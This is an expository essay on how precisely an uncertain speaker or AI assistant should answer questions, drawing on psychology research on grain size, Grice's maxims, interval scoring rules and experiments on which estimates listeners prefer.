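# Accuracy, informativeness and grain size: what research on human judgment implies for how precisely assistants should answer

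## What grain size is and why uncertainty forces a choice

Most factual questions have several correct answers, which differ in how precise they are. In an example from *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008), a person can correctly answer the question "How old was John F. Kennedy at the time of his assassination?" with "46", "in his mid 40s", "between 40 and 60" or "quite young". Psychologists call an answer's level of precision its grain size. The answer "46" has a fine grain, and "between 40 and 60" has a coarse one.

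Someone who knows Kennedy's age has little to decide, but someone who is unsure must choose between a narrow answer that may be wrong and a broad one that may be useless. Since about 1990, psychologists have studied how speakers make this choice and how listeners judge the result. Computer scientists have since taken up the same problem for AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions with a language model (a system trained to produce text). An assistant may also have good evidence for the decade of an event but poor evidence for the exact day. It is an open question how far assistants should handle such cases the way people do.

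Suppose the speaker half remembers that Kennedy was about 45. She thinks there is a 25% chance that he was 45, a 20% chance each for 44 and 46, and a 10% chance each for 43 and 47, with the remaining 15% spread over other ages, nearly all of it between 40 and 60. By her own estimate, the answer "45" has a 25% chance of being right, "44 to 46" has 65%, "43 to 47" has 85%, and "between 40 and 60" has almost 100%. Whatever her beliefs, a range that contains a narrower one is at least as likely to be right. Ackerman and Goldsmith add that people typically remember the gist of something after they have forgotten the details, so she may still know that Kennedy was in his 40s after forgetting his exact age.

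The listener, meanwhile, learns less at every step. "44 to 46" leaves three possible ages and "between 40 and 60" leaves 21. (Width alone guarantees nothing, though. "Between 50 and 70" is much coarser than "45 to 47", and it is wrong.)

### Grain and informativeness

Everyday language has many ways to signal grain size. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, compare a man who promises to come at "5:00 pm" with one who promises to come "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15, but the delay seems worse in the man who said "5:00 pm" because he committed himself to a more precise time. Similarly, "60 minutes" implies more precision than "an hour", although both name the same duration.

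Researchers usually measure the grain of a numerical answer by interval width, the distance between the two ends of the stated range. For names and places, they use levels of generality. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) list "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright" as correct answers to the question "Who wrote *The Adding Machine*?" Coarsening means replacing an answer with a less specific one that is more likely to be correct.

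Informativeness is how far an answer narrows the possibilities for the listener. Researchers often measure it on the logarithm of the width, so that each tenfold narrowing counts the same: going from a century to a decade adds as much as going from a decade to a year. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use such a scale for dates. They treat an answer a thousand years wide as worth nothing and an exact day as worth 1. An answer *w* years wide then scores

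$$G(w) = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

which gives a century about 0.18, a decade 0.36 and a year 0.54.

When an answer has no width to measure, one can count the possibilities it leaves open. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, treat the claim that someone was born in London as narrowing the set of all people to those born in London. The smaller the remaining set, the more informative the claim. The least informative answers require no knowledge of the subject. Yona and colleagues give the example of answering "Earth" when asked where an actress was born.

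These measures use the width of an answer as a stand-in for its usefulness. This is convenient but sometimes inaccurate, because width doesn't account for what the listener wants to know. For someone who asks only whether Kennedy lived to 50, "in his 40s" is as useful as "46".

### Two meanings of "accuracy"

The choice between narrow and broad answers is usually called an "accuracy-informativeness trade-off", the subtitle of Yaniv and Foster's 1995 article *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. "Accuracy" has two senses in this literature, and several later arguments depend on the difference.

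In one sense, an answer is accurate if it contains the truth. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) uses "accuracy" in this sense, to mean the probability that an answer includes the true value. Yona and colleagues similarly count a language model's answer as accurate if it matches a reference answer at any grain, so "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both accurate answers for Barack Obama's date of birth.

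In the other sense, an accurate answer is close to the truth. The international vocabulary of metrology (JCGM, *measurement accuracy*) defines accuracy this way, as closeness of agreement between a measured value and the true value. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, also treat accuracy as distance from the truth, but they divide that distance by the width of the interval and call the result the normalised error.

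An answer is *correct* if it contains the true value, however wide it is. Its *closeness* is how near its midpoint or best guess is to the true value, whether or not the interval contains that value. In an example from Yaniv and Foster's 1990 paper, a person is 39 years old, and one estimate puts the age at 25 to 40 while another puts it at 40 to 42. The first estimate is correct, but the second is closer because its midpoint is 41, compared with 32.5 for the first.

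| Estimate | Correct? | Distance from midpoint to truth | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 40 | yes | 6.5 years | 0.43 |
| 40 to 42 | no | 2 years | 1 |

The broad estimate wins on correctness and on normalised error, while the narrow one wins on closeness, by a good margin.

Whether a speaker faces a trade-off depends on which sense of accuracy she cares about. If she widens "44 to 46" to "35 to 55", her answer is more likely to be correct but less informative. The midpoint stays at 45, so its closeness to the truth doesn't change. A speaker who cared only about closeness could therefore state her best guess as finely as she liked. Studies find that listeners often prefer a narrow estimate that misses the truth to a broad one that contains it. They may be undervaluing truth, or they may reasonably want a number that is nearly right. The second explanation is harder to defend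 for names, because there is often no obvious sense in which the wrong playwright is close to the right one.

An interval is correct if it contains the true value. The hit rate of a set of intervals is the share that are correct, and calibration is the match between that hit rate and the speaker's stated confidence. If someone gives fifty intervals and claims 90% confidence in each, good calibration means that about 45 contain the true value. If only 25 do, the intervals are too narrow for the stated confidence, which researchers call overprecision. But calibration is a weak test of knowledge. As some students remarked in Yaniv and Foster's classroom demonstrations, a person asked for 95% intervals could answer 95% of the questions with an enormous range such as "zero to one billion". If that person answered the rest wrongly, they would be perfectly calibrated, but their answers would be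 useless.

### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, described talk as a cooperative activity in which speakers generally follow certain maxims and listeners presume that they do. Under the maxims of quality, speakers should try to say what is true, and in particular: "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Under the maxims of quantity, they should be as informative as the purposes of the exchange require, and no more.

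Grice had doubts about the "no more" half. He thought too much information might only waste time, though it can also mislead a listener who looks for a point in the extra detail. Most people who asked Kennedy's age would find an answer in days odd.

How precise an answer needs to be depends on the question. Ackerman and Goldsmith compare the population of New York with the number of players on a hockey team. A range spanning 100 people would be absurdly precise for the city but useless for the team.

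A speaker who knows the answer can satisfy both quality and quantity. An uncertain speaker may lack evidence for any answer precise enough to help, and then she must either say more than she has evidence for or say less than the listener needs. Grice called this a clash, and his example is a choice of grain size. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one wants to visit a friend on the way. He asks where the friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague for planning a route, but the listener has no reason to think the speaker is being unhelpful, so he concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town it is. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way, without stating it, a conversational implicature.

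So in a cooperative conversation, a speaker who gives a coarse answer also shows the listener the limits of her knowledge. Likewise, a listener who hears "46" will presume that the speaker has grounds for saying 46 rather than 45 or 47. If she was guessing, she has misled the listener about her evidence, even if the guess is correct.

In the French example, quantity gives way to quality. Grice observed that people judge a speaker who says something he believes to be false more harshly than one who is long-winded. He considered ranking the requirement not to say what one believes to be false above all the others, but he did not make it a rule that quantity gives way to quality. Evidence can also be more or less adequate, and he did not say how much a speaker needs for a given level of detail. Ackerman and Goldsmith's own account gives the speaker two thresholds, a lowest acceptable confidence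 and a coarsest acceptable grain, which can conflict.

### Grain, stated confidence and abstention

Coarsening an answer is one of three ways to deal with doubt. Goldsmith and colleagues imagine a witness to an accident that happened at 5:17, who has sworn to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. "Between noon and midnight" would be the safest way to avoid saying anything false, but it would fall far short of the whole truth. She can change the grain of her answer and say "between 5:00 and 5:30", give a precise time with less confidence, as in "5:20, I think", or abstain by declining to give a substantive answer, as in "I don't remember".

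Linguists have drawn a similar distinction between changing what a statement says and changing the speaker's commitment to it. *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic research from the European University Viadrina, traces this distinction to a 1982 study by Prince, Frader and Bosk of how physicians talk to one another. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, which changes what would make the sentence true. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which changes only how committed the speaker is to it. The survey agrees with Skelton's objection that the distinction holds up only in the abstract and describes sentences better than language in use. People do mix the two freely, as in "I think it was around five", but the distinction still matters for scoring answers. If an accident happened at 5:17, "between 5:00 and 5:30" is correct, while "5:20, I think" gives the wrong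 time even though it signals uncertainty.

A hedge also doesn't show which part of an answer is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh use the example of Albert Einstein's date of birth, 14 March 1879. If a speaker says "probably 10 March 1879", she may be certain of the month but unsure of the day, she may know the year and be guessing at the rest, or she may remember a birthday in March but be unsure of the year. A listener who needs only the year can't tell whether to rely on it. If she said "March 1879" or "1879" instead, the listener would know that she was sure of the year.

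Coarsening the answer to "1879" has its own drawback, since it leaves out the hedged date, which was wrong by only four days. The speaker can keep some of that information by combining coarsening with hedging, as in "1879, probably in March".

Another difficulty with hedges, raised by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, is that listeners cannot easily tell how much doubt "likely" or "I guess" expresses. A percentage can also mislead, because the 80% chance a language model attaches to an answer may describe the model's own confidence and be a poor guide to how often such answers are correct. Jiang and colleagues propose treating every claim as a commitment to a set of possible states of the world, which is small for a precise claim and larger for a coarse one. Abstention is the limiting case, in which the speaker rules nothing out.

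That is logically neat, but it leaves out part of what happens in conversation. A person with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* first appeared could say "sometime between 1880 and 1970", Ackerman and Goldsmith's example of a ridiculously coarse answer. "I don't know" rules out fewer dates, but it plainly admits ignorance, so the listener can ask someone else.

### Why assistants face the same choice

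Yona and colleagues describe how a person's answer to a question about someone's date of birth depends on how well they know that someone. A parent gives the full date, a fan of a celebrity perhaps gives the year or the decade, and a stranger says "I don't know". An assistant gets questions about both famous and obscure people, and for each question it has to choose a grain size, with or without a hedge, or abstain.

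In longer answers, the choice of grain size can come up several times in one sentence. Goren and colleagues give the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which makes separate claims about nationality, profession and date of birth. A model's confidence may be low for the day but high for everything else. Refusing to write the biography would discard all of the information, and deleting the sentence would discard its sound claims along with the doubtful one. Changing the date to "July 1897" removes only the day.

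The uncertain part of an answer can be something other than a number. In February 2023, a demonstration of Bard, Google's assistant at the time, said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Such pictures had existed for nearly two decades, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value amid the scrutiny that followed. Goren and colleagues point out that a less specific sentence, saying only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets, would have been true and still worth reading.

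## Models of how accuracy and informativeness are weighed

A speaker deciding how narrow an answer to give needs a way to weigh informativeness against the chance of being correct. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have each proposed one, and people with the same knowledge can end up giving very different answers depending on which proposal they follow.

### The additive model

Yaniv and Foster's 1995 article models how a listener who has since learned the truth judges an estimate. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, reproduce the equation:

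$$L = \frac{|t-m|}{g} + a \ln g$$

Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the midpoint of the interval and *g* is its width. *L* is a loss, so lower is better. The fraction is the normalised error. The logarithm grows as the interval widens, so it penalises uninformative answers. The weight *a* sets how much the listener minds width compared with error. Isengildina and Mattos give *a* as 0.74 in Yaniv and Foster's model.

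The previous section gave two estimates of a 39-year-old's age, "25 to 40" and "40 to 42". With *a* = 0.74, the broad estimate has a loss of 0.43 + 2.00 = 2.43, and the narrow one has a loss of 1 + 0.51 = 1.51. The narrow estimate has the lower loss even though it is incorrect. A listener would prefer the broad one only if they cared much less about width, with *a* below about 0.28.

The model can favour the wider of two answers. Yaniv and Foster compare two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations, which had 159 members in 1987. The midpoints of "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" are almost equally far from the truth, but the normalised error is about 1.5 for the first and 14 for the second. The second estimate does worse under the model because it is given with far more precision.

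The equation has no term for whether the interval contains the truth. An interval contains it when the normalised error is 0.5 or less, but the loss rises smoothly through that point, so an interval that just misses the truth is only slightly worse than one that just includes it.

### The best width for such a listener

Suppose a speaker wants to please this listener. She doesn't know *t*, so she can only minimise the loss she expects. Her midpoint affects only the normalised error, and she should put it at the median of her belief, because that makes the expected distance to the truth, E|*t* − *m*|, as small as possible. To find the best width, she sets the derivative of the expected loss to zero:

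$$-\frac{E|t-m|}{g^2} + \frac{a}{g} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{E|t-m|}{a}$$

So the width she states should be proportional to the error she expects. If *a* = 1, the two are equal, which matches Yaniv and Foster's 1990 hypothesis that people give a date in decades when they expect to be about ten years off.

Suppose her belief is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s*. The expected distance is then about 0.80*s*, and the best width and its hit rate follow from *a*. The table includes the weight of 0.49 that Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) estimated in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, after running a modified version of the 1995 experiment with 98 people. The hit rates assume that her errors are as large as she expects.

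| Weight *a* | Best width | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80*s* | 31% |
| 0.74 (Yaniv and Foster) | 1.08*s* | 41% |
| 0.7 | 1.14*s* | 43% |
| 0.6 | 1.33*s* | 49% |
| 0.49 (Quillien and colleagues) | 1.63*s* | 58% |
| 0.20 | 3.99*s* | 95% |

If she thinks an event happened around 1920, with a standard deviation *s* of ten years, then at *a* = 0.74 she should say roughly "1915 to 1925". Her 95% interval would be "1900 to 1940". Because the best width is proportional to *s*, her hit rate will be the same on subjects she knows well and those she barely knows.

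A speaker like this will look overprecise. If a psychologist asks her for 95% intervals and she answers in her usual way, only 41% will contain the truth, close to the 43% that Yaniv and Foster observed when they asked students for 95% intervals. The match is suggestive but not proof, because someone who sincerely tried to give 95% intervals but thought her errors were 3.6 times smaller than they are would also have a hit rate of 41%. We therefore can't tell from a hit rate alone whether a speaker overrates her knowledge or is giving listeners the kind of answer they like. The prediction also depends on the shape of the first speaker's belief. At *a* = 0.74, a completely flat belief gives a hit rate of 34%, and a sharply peaked one with long tails (a Laplace distribution) gives 49%.

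The derivation depends on the equation giving no bonus for containing the truth. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students what they would pay for interval forecasts of a share price, starting from a reference forecast priced at $30. When they accounted separately for whether a forecast contained the true price, students would pay about $4 more for one that did. The students would also pay $0.67 less for each unit of normalised error and $1.19 less for each unit of ln *g*.

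On these estimates, the best interval for a normal belief is about 3.7*s* wide, with a hit rate of about 94%. Without the $4 bonus for containing the truth, it would be only 0.45*s* wide, with a hit rate of 18%. The sample was small, and Isengildina and Mattos warn that the dollar figures depend on their reference forecast, so the 94% can't be assumed to hold for listeners in general. But even a modest bonus could matter more than the exact value of *a*. If listeners do give one, speakers who serve them have much less reason to be overprecise.

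### Width as a signal of uncertainty

Quillien and colleagues suggest that listeners judge estimates roughly as the additive model describes because they treat an interval as shorthand for the speaker's whole belief. A listener told that the United Nations has "165 to 185" members would imagine a bell curve centred on 175, with a standard deviation equal to some multiple *k* of the interval's width. The higher this curve is at the true value, the better the listener would judge the answer to be.

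The value of *k* that best fitted their participants' choices was 0.74, which is unrelated to the 0.74 in the additive model. A speaker who wants such listeners to infer her actual uncertainty should therefore state an interval of width *s*/0.74, or about 1.35*s*. This interval extends 0.67*s* to either side of her best guess and contains the truth half the time.

On this account, a hit rate of 50% needn't mislead anyone, because the listener doesn't expect the interval to be almost certain to contain the truth. But the speaker and listener have to share this convention. If the listener reads the interval as a 95% range, he will think the speaker's standard deviation is about a third of its actual size.

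The additive model fitted participants' choices slightly better than the bell-curve model did. Its predictions correlated at 0.915 with the share of participants who chose each estimate, compared with 0.865 for the bell-curve model. However, the two models' predictions correlated at 0.951 with each other, so this experiment is only weak evidence for preferring one over the other.

### The interval score

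The models so far describe what listeners seem to like. Someone who commissions forecasts instead needs to reward forecasters so that it is in their interest to give honest intervals.

Under the simplest reward schemes, forecasters can score well without giving useful answers. They can give a range so wide that it can't miss if only hits count, or a single number if only narrowness counts, even when they know nothing. If the scheme rewards calibration over many questions, they can mix enormous ranges with a few deliberate misses, a trick that Yaniv and Foster's students spotted.

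Combining a reward for hits with a penalty for width is also risky, because it can lead the least certain forecaster to give the most precise answer. Suppose a hit earns one point and each year of width loses 0.05 points. A forecaster with a normal belief and a standard deviation of two years does best with an interval 6.7 years wide, and one with a standard deviation of five years does best with 9.7 years. But for a forecaster with a standard deviation of ten years, each extra year of width adds at most 0.04 to the chance of a hit. Widening the interval always lowers her expected score, so her best answer is a single date.

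The interval score, which goes back to Winkler in 1972, avoids this by making the penalty for a miss depend on its size. In the form that Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, analyse, a forecaster asked for confidence level *c* receives the penalty

$$S = g + \frac{2}{1-c}\, d$$

where *d* is the distance from the truth to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains the truth. For 90% intervals, each unit of width costs 1 and each unit of a miss costs 20.

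A forecaster asked for a 90% interval minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting the central 90% interval of her actual beliefs. Raising the upper end by one small step always adds one step of width to the penalty, but it removes twenty steps of penalty if the truth lies above the interval. Raising it therefore lowers her expected penalty as long as she believes the chance that the truth lies above is more than one in twenty, so she should stop when exactly 5% of her belief lies above the upper end. The same reasoning leaves 5% below the lower end.

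This score doesn't always favour broad answers either. For the 39-year-old, "25 to 40" has a penalty of 15 at any confidence level. "40 to 42" misses by one year, so its penalty is 22 for a requested 90% interval but only 6 for a 50% interval. The narrow estimate has the lower penalty whenever *c* is below about 85%.

For a speaker with a normal belief, then, pleasing an additive listener with *a* = 0.74 is equivalent to minimising the interval score at *c* = 41%. In practice, though, a client who uses the interval score chooses and announces the confidence level. The preference of Yaniv and Foster's listener implies a confidence level that he never states and may not be aware of. If he takes the interval to be a 95% range, he will misjudge how much the speaker knows.

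Many scoring rules reward honest central intervals. Brehmer and Gneiting also show that, under mild conditions, the interval score and its trivial variants are the only ones that treat misses above and below the interval alike and give the same result when every value shifts by the same amount. Organisers of large forecasting competitions, including the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, have used versions of the interval score.

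Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for practically relevant classes of beliefs, no scoring rule makes it the best strategy to report the shortest interval with a given probability honestly. The shortest interval differs from the central one when a belief is lopsided. If a train is most likely to be on time and longer delays are increasingly unlikely, the shortest 90% interval for its delay starts at zero, while the central one leaves out the smallest 5% of delays. So a request for "the narrowest range you're 90% sure of" can't be paired with a reward that always makes the honest answer best.

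### "Good Guesses"

Both the additive loss and the interval score need a width and a distance, which names and categories lack. In *Good Guesses*, the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) propose a model for questions with a list of possible answers. In their main example, the question is which law school a student called Latif will choose. He has offers from four, and based on past applicants with the same offers, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU.

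"Yale" seems a reasonable guess, although it is probably false. "Yale or Harvard" is reasonable too. "Yale or Stanford" is odd, and so is "not Yale", even though each is more likely to be true than "Yale". Dorst and Mandelkern explain this pattern by giving a guess *p* the expected value

$$V(p) = P(p) \times J^{Q(p)}$$

where *P*(*p*) is the probability that the guess is true and *Q*(*p*) is the share of possible answers that it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its *Q* is 0.75. *J* is a number, at least 1, that represents how much the guesser values informativeness. A false guess is worth nothing. A true one is worth 1 if it rules out nothing, and its worth approaches *J* as it rules out nearly everything.

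| Guess | Probability | Value if *J* = 2 | Value if *J* = 5 | Value if *J* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Any of the four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As *J* rises, the best guess becomes more specific. It is "any of the four" up to *J* = 1.67, three schools up to 2.80, two schools up to 10.25, and "Yale" alone beyond that. "Yale or Stanford" is never best, because "Yale or Harvard" rules out just as many schools and is more likely to be true. "Not Yale" is worse than "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" for the same reason.

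Unlike the additive model, this one scores a near miss no higher than any other wrong answer, so it suits names better than dates. Informativeness also depends on the question. If the same guesser is asked "Will Latif go to Yale?", she should say no, since "yes" and "no" each rule out one answer and "no" has a 62% chance of being right. So she may guess "Yale" when asked where he will go, and "no" when asked whether he will go to Yale. Dorst and Mandelkern accept this, but *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) treats it as an unsolved problem, on the grounds that a rational person's guesses should be coherent with one another.

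*Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a study that challenges Dorst and Mandelkern's model. People looked at a box of twelve balls and guessed the colour of one drawn at random, naming as many of the four colours as they liked. The model fitted the guesses quite well overall, but it failed on a box with five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of the last. It predicted that most people would name two colours, but they mostly named one or three. If the box has five red balls, three blue and three yellow, "red or blue" is a strange guess because it suggests that blue is more likely than yellow. Quillien and colleagues' own theory, that a guess is a rough sketch of the speaker's whole belief, accounts for this.

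Under the formula, the split could arise because guessers had different values of *J*. For this box, anyone with a *J* below about 3.6 should name at least three colours, and anyone with a *J* above about 6.6 should name one. But the formula also implies that no individual should prefer both a shorter and a longer guess to one in between. Each colour added to a guess raises its probability by a smaller proportion than the one before, while always reducing informativeness by the same factor, so once adding a colour isn't worthwhile, adding another can't be.

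In *Guesses as compressed probability distributions*, an earlier version of their paper, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas asked participants to rate guesses about a box with nine balls of one colour and one ball of each of three other colours. Some participants gave higher ratings both to naming only the main colour and to naming all four than to naming two or three.

The same rating studies cast doubt on whether people have a stable *J*. Of 77 participants, 38 were best described as rating guesses purely by their probability, which is equivalent to *J* = 1. But when people composed their own guesses, most named a single colour for the nine-ball box, although naming all four was certain to be right. Quillien and colleagues suspect that the rating task itself pushed participants towards probability, because it was the only standard they had an explicit concept of. If so, the weight on informativeness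 depends partly on how people are asked, and a value estimated from ratings may not apply to conversation.

In all these models, enough accuracy can make up for a lack of informativeness, and vice versa. Ackerman and Goldsmith's two thresholds rule this out, because an answer has to clear both to be satisfactory.

### When the rewards arrive

Yaniv and Foster (1997) suggest that timing may push speakers further towards narrow answers, for a reason unrelated to what listeners ultimately want. A listener can tell how informative an estimate is as soon as he hears it, so the speaker gets credit for precision at once. The listener can judge its accuracy only when the truth comes out, which is usually later. Yaniv and Foster didn't test this idea, but the additive model makes it easy to see how large the effect could be.

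Often, the truth never comes out, or nobody goes back to compare it with what the speaker said. Suppose listeners check only a fraction *q* of answers, and the speaker suffers for her errors only when they do. Her expected loss becomes

$$q\,\frac{E|t-m|}{g} + a \ln g$$

and her best width shrinks to *q* times what it was. With *a* = 0.74 and half of all answers checked, her hit rate falls from 41% to 21%. Even demanding listeners don't escape the problem. If their weight is 0.20, a speaker whose answers they always check should give intervals that contain the truth 95% of the time. If they check one answer in four, the best hit rate for her drops to 38%. A speaker who discounts later criticism because it is distant has the same incentive, even if the criticism is sure to come.

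A speaker with accurate beliefs may give overprecise answers for two reasons. She may be giving listeners the balance of accuracy and informativeness they would still choose after learning the truth, or she may be exploiting how seldom they learn it. Her intervals could be equally narrow in both cases, but only in the second would listeners have been better off with wider ones. Forecasting competitions remove the second incentive because the organisers wait for the outcome and then penalise each forecaster for both width and misses.

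## Experiments on which estimates listeners prefer

The additive model of what listeners want is based on experiments in which people compared two estimates after learning the truth. Most of them chose a narrow interval that missed the truth over a broad one that contained it. The usual interpretation is that listeners accept some error in return for a more informative answer, but other explanations fit the same choices. In experiments that posed the question differently, listeners cared a good deal about whether a range contained the truth.

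### The senator's aides and the ranking studies

Yaniv and Foster described an early version of the experiment in 1990. They asked people to imagine being a senator who is preparing an argument and gets quick estimates of missing figures from two aides. The senator later compares the estimates with the truth. One question was how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987. Aide A answered "$20 to 40 billion" and aide B answered "$18 to 20 billion". The true figure was $22.5 billion. Participants then said which aide they would rather consult in future.

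Most participants chose aide B, whose interval did not contain the true value. Yaniv and Foster (1990) did not report the exact share for this question, only that their model predicted participants' preferences.

In three studies by Yaniv and Foster (1995), participants ranked estimates in order of preference. In the best-known item, they learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and compared the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Yaniv and Foster (1997) report that 90% preferred "140 to 150". In another item, participants learned that the air distance between Chicago and New York was 713 miles. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports that 90% preferred "730 to 780 miles" to "700 to 1500 miles".

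These choices imply a minimum value of *a*, the weight a listener gives to width in the additive loss. For the UN item, the normalised error is 14/10 = 1.4 for the narrow estimate and 16/250 = 0.06 for the broad one, a difference of 1.34. The narrow estimate is also 25 times narrower, which reduces its relative loss by *a* × ln 25, or 3.22*a*. It therefore has the lower loss once *a* exceeds about 0.42. For education spending, the normalised errors are 1.75 and 0.375 and the narrow interval is ten times narrower, so *a* has to exceed 0.60.

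| Question and truth | Narrow estimate | Broad estimate | Distance from midpoint to truth (narrow, broad) | Narrow wins if *a* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN members: 159 | 140 to 150 | 50 to 300 | 14, 16 | 0.42 |
| Education spending: $22.5 billion | $18 to 20 billion | $20 to 40 billion | 3.5, 7.5 | 0.60 |
| Chicago to New York: 713 miles | 730 to 780 | 700 to 1500 | 42, 387 | 0.13 |

Yaniv and Foster's weight of 0.74 is above all three thresholds, but Quillien and colleagues' weight of 0.49 is above only two and would make the broad answer on education spending the better one. The education item is therefore fairly close, while on the distance item almost any listener who minds width at all should choose the narrow answer. A 90% majority on that item is thus very weak evidence of how much people value informativeness.

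### Do listeners want precision or closeness?

In all three items in the table, the midpoint of the narrow interval is closer to the truth than the midpoint of the wide one. The same is true of the estimates "25 to 40" and "40 to 42" for the age of a 39-year-old. Participants knew the truth when they chose, so they could see which answer had come closer. They would have made the same choices whether they were trading error for informativeness, as the usual reading holds, or only wanted a number close to the truth, regardless of the interval's width.

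This matters because a listener who accepts some error in exchange for informativeness would like the speaker to narrow her interval even if her best guess stays the same. Narrowing it doesn't help a listener who wants that guess to be close to the truth, and who would rather she knew more.

The UN item looks like the best evidence against the closeness explanation. The two midpoints miss by 14 and 16 members, and it's hard to believe that a difference of two members persuaded 90% of people. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that explanation. Across 16 studies of predictions stated as single numbers, people reacted less to each additional unit of error, so an increase in error from zero to two bothers them more than an increase from 14 to 16.

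However, the comparison of 14 with 16 assumes that a listener turns "50 to 300" into 175, and he may not. Teigen and colleagues cite research by Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory which found that some people regard all the values inside a range as equally likely. If a listener picked a number at random from "50 to 300", he would miss the truth by 64 members on average, compared with 14 if he picked from "140 to 150". For education spending, the average misses would be $7.8 billion for the broad range and $3.5 billion for the narrow one. A listener who cares only about ending up with a good number therefore has a strong reason to prefer "140 to 150", so the closeness explanation remains possible.

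A better test would attach a best guess to the broad range. Suppose one aide says "140 to 150" and the other says "60 to 260, most likely 160". The additive model still predicts a preference for the narrow answer for any *a* above 0.47, because the broad one is 20 times as wide. A listener who wants the closest estimate should choose the broad answer, since its best guess is off by only one. None of the items that Yaniv and Foster describe in their 1990 and 1997 papers has this form, because whenever only one of the two estimates contains the truth, the other has the closer midpoint.

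Isengildina and Mattos's share-price study comes closer to testing whether listeners care about correctness in its own right, because it counted correctness separately from normalised error and width. Its 39 students put a $4 premium on estimates that contained the true price, which is some evidence that listeners do.

### Bold predictions that just miss

Another experiment, which Teigen and colleagues compare with the ranking studies, used predictions that have no midpoint. Participants imagined two students who each predicted the height of the next person to enter a classroom. One said over 6 feet 8 inches, and the other said under 6 feet 8 inches. The person was 6 feet 7 inches tall. Among participants who only had to choose the better predictor, 56% picked the student who said "over". The share fell to about 40% among those who also had to explain their choice.

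Few participants made the same choice when the experimenters changed the heights to 5 feet 8 inches and 5 feet 7 inches. The mistaken student again missed by an inch, but "over 5 feet 8 inches" describes about half of adults, so it isn't a bold prediction. People seem to forgive a near miss when the prediction was unlikely to come true by luck.

It makes sense to reward that. Nearly everyone is under 6 feet 8 inches, so a student who knows nothing can safely predict a height below that. A student who says "over 6 feet 8 inches" presumably has some reason to expect an unusually tall person, and one did walk in. But closeness can also explain this result. A typical person over 6 feet 8 inches is only an inch or two taller than the person who came in, while a typical person under that height is about a foot shorter. With the moderate heights, neither student has this advantage.

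The share of participants who forgave the miss also depended on whether they had to give reasons. They may have found it awkward to defend a wrong answer, even one they thought showed more insight. If so, a listener who has to justify relying on an adviser might care more about correctness than one who chooses privately.

### The edge of a range

Teigen and colleagues ran an experiment in which the wide forecast contained the outcome but the narrow forecast had the closer best guess. The participants were 170 psychology students in Norway, each of whom saw only wide forecasts or only narrow ones. In the flood scenario, the wide forecast was that floodwater would extend 2 to 8 km from a river, most likely 5 km. The narrow forecast was 5 to 7 km, most likely 6 km. The water reached 8 km, which only the wide range included, but the narrow forecast's best guess was off by 2 km rather than 3 km.

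In a second scenario, the two best guesses differed more in how close they were to the true value. One geologist predicted that lava would flow 10 to 50 km, most likely 25 km, and another predicted 20 to 40 km, most likely 35 km. The lava flowed 45 km, so the first geologist's best guess was off by 20 km and the second's by 10 km.

Students rated how correct the geologist had been, from 1 ("completely wrong") to 7 ("completely correct"). Across the two scenarios, average ratings were between 4.7 and 5.0 for the wide forecasts and between 3.2 and 3.7 for the narrow forecasts, which were closer but missed the range.

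The additive model wrongly predicts the students' ratings in the lava scenario for every positive value of *a*, so the students weren't rating what the model calls loss. If *m* is the best guess, as Yaniv and Foster intended when a speaker states one, both forecasts have a normalised error of 0.5, and the narrow one has the lower loss only because of its width.

Teigen and colleagues call this pattern the boundary effect. Listeners treat a range as a category that an outcome either belongs to or doesn't. In another of their experiments, with 248 Americans, geologist A predicted "with 50% probability" that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 km, and geologist B predicted "with 90% probability" that it would extend 2 to 9 km. Depending on the condition, the water reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, always outside A's range and within B's. The average correctness rating was 3.2 for A and 6.1 for B.

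Yet the two geologists had said almost the same thing. If their beliefs followed bell curves, both forecasts imply a best guess of 5.5 km and a standard deviation of slightly over 2 km, and differ only in how much of the curve the stated range covers. A had also warned that the outcome was as likely to fall outside the range as inside it, but participants still called the forecast wrong when the outcome fell outside.

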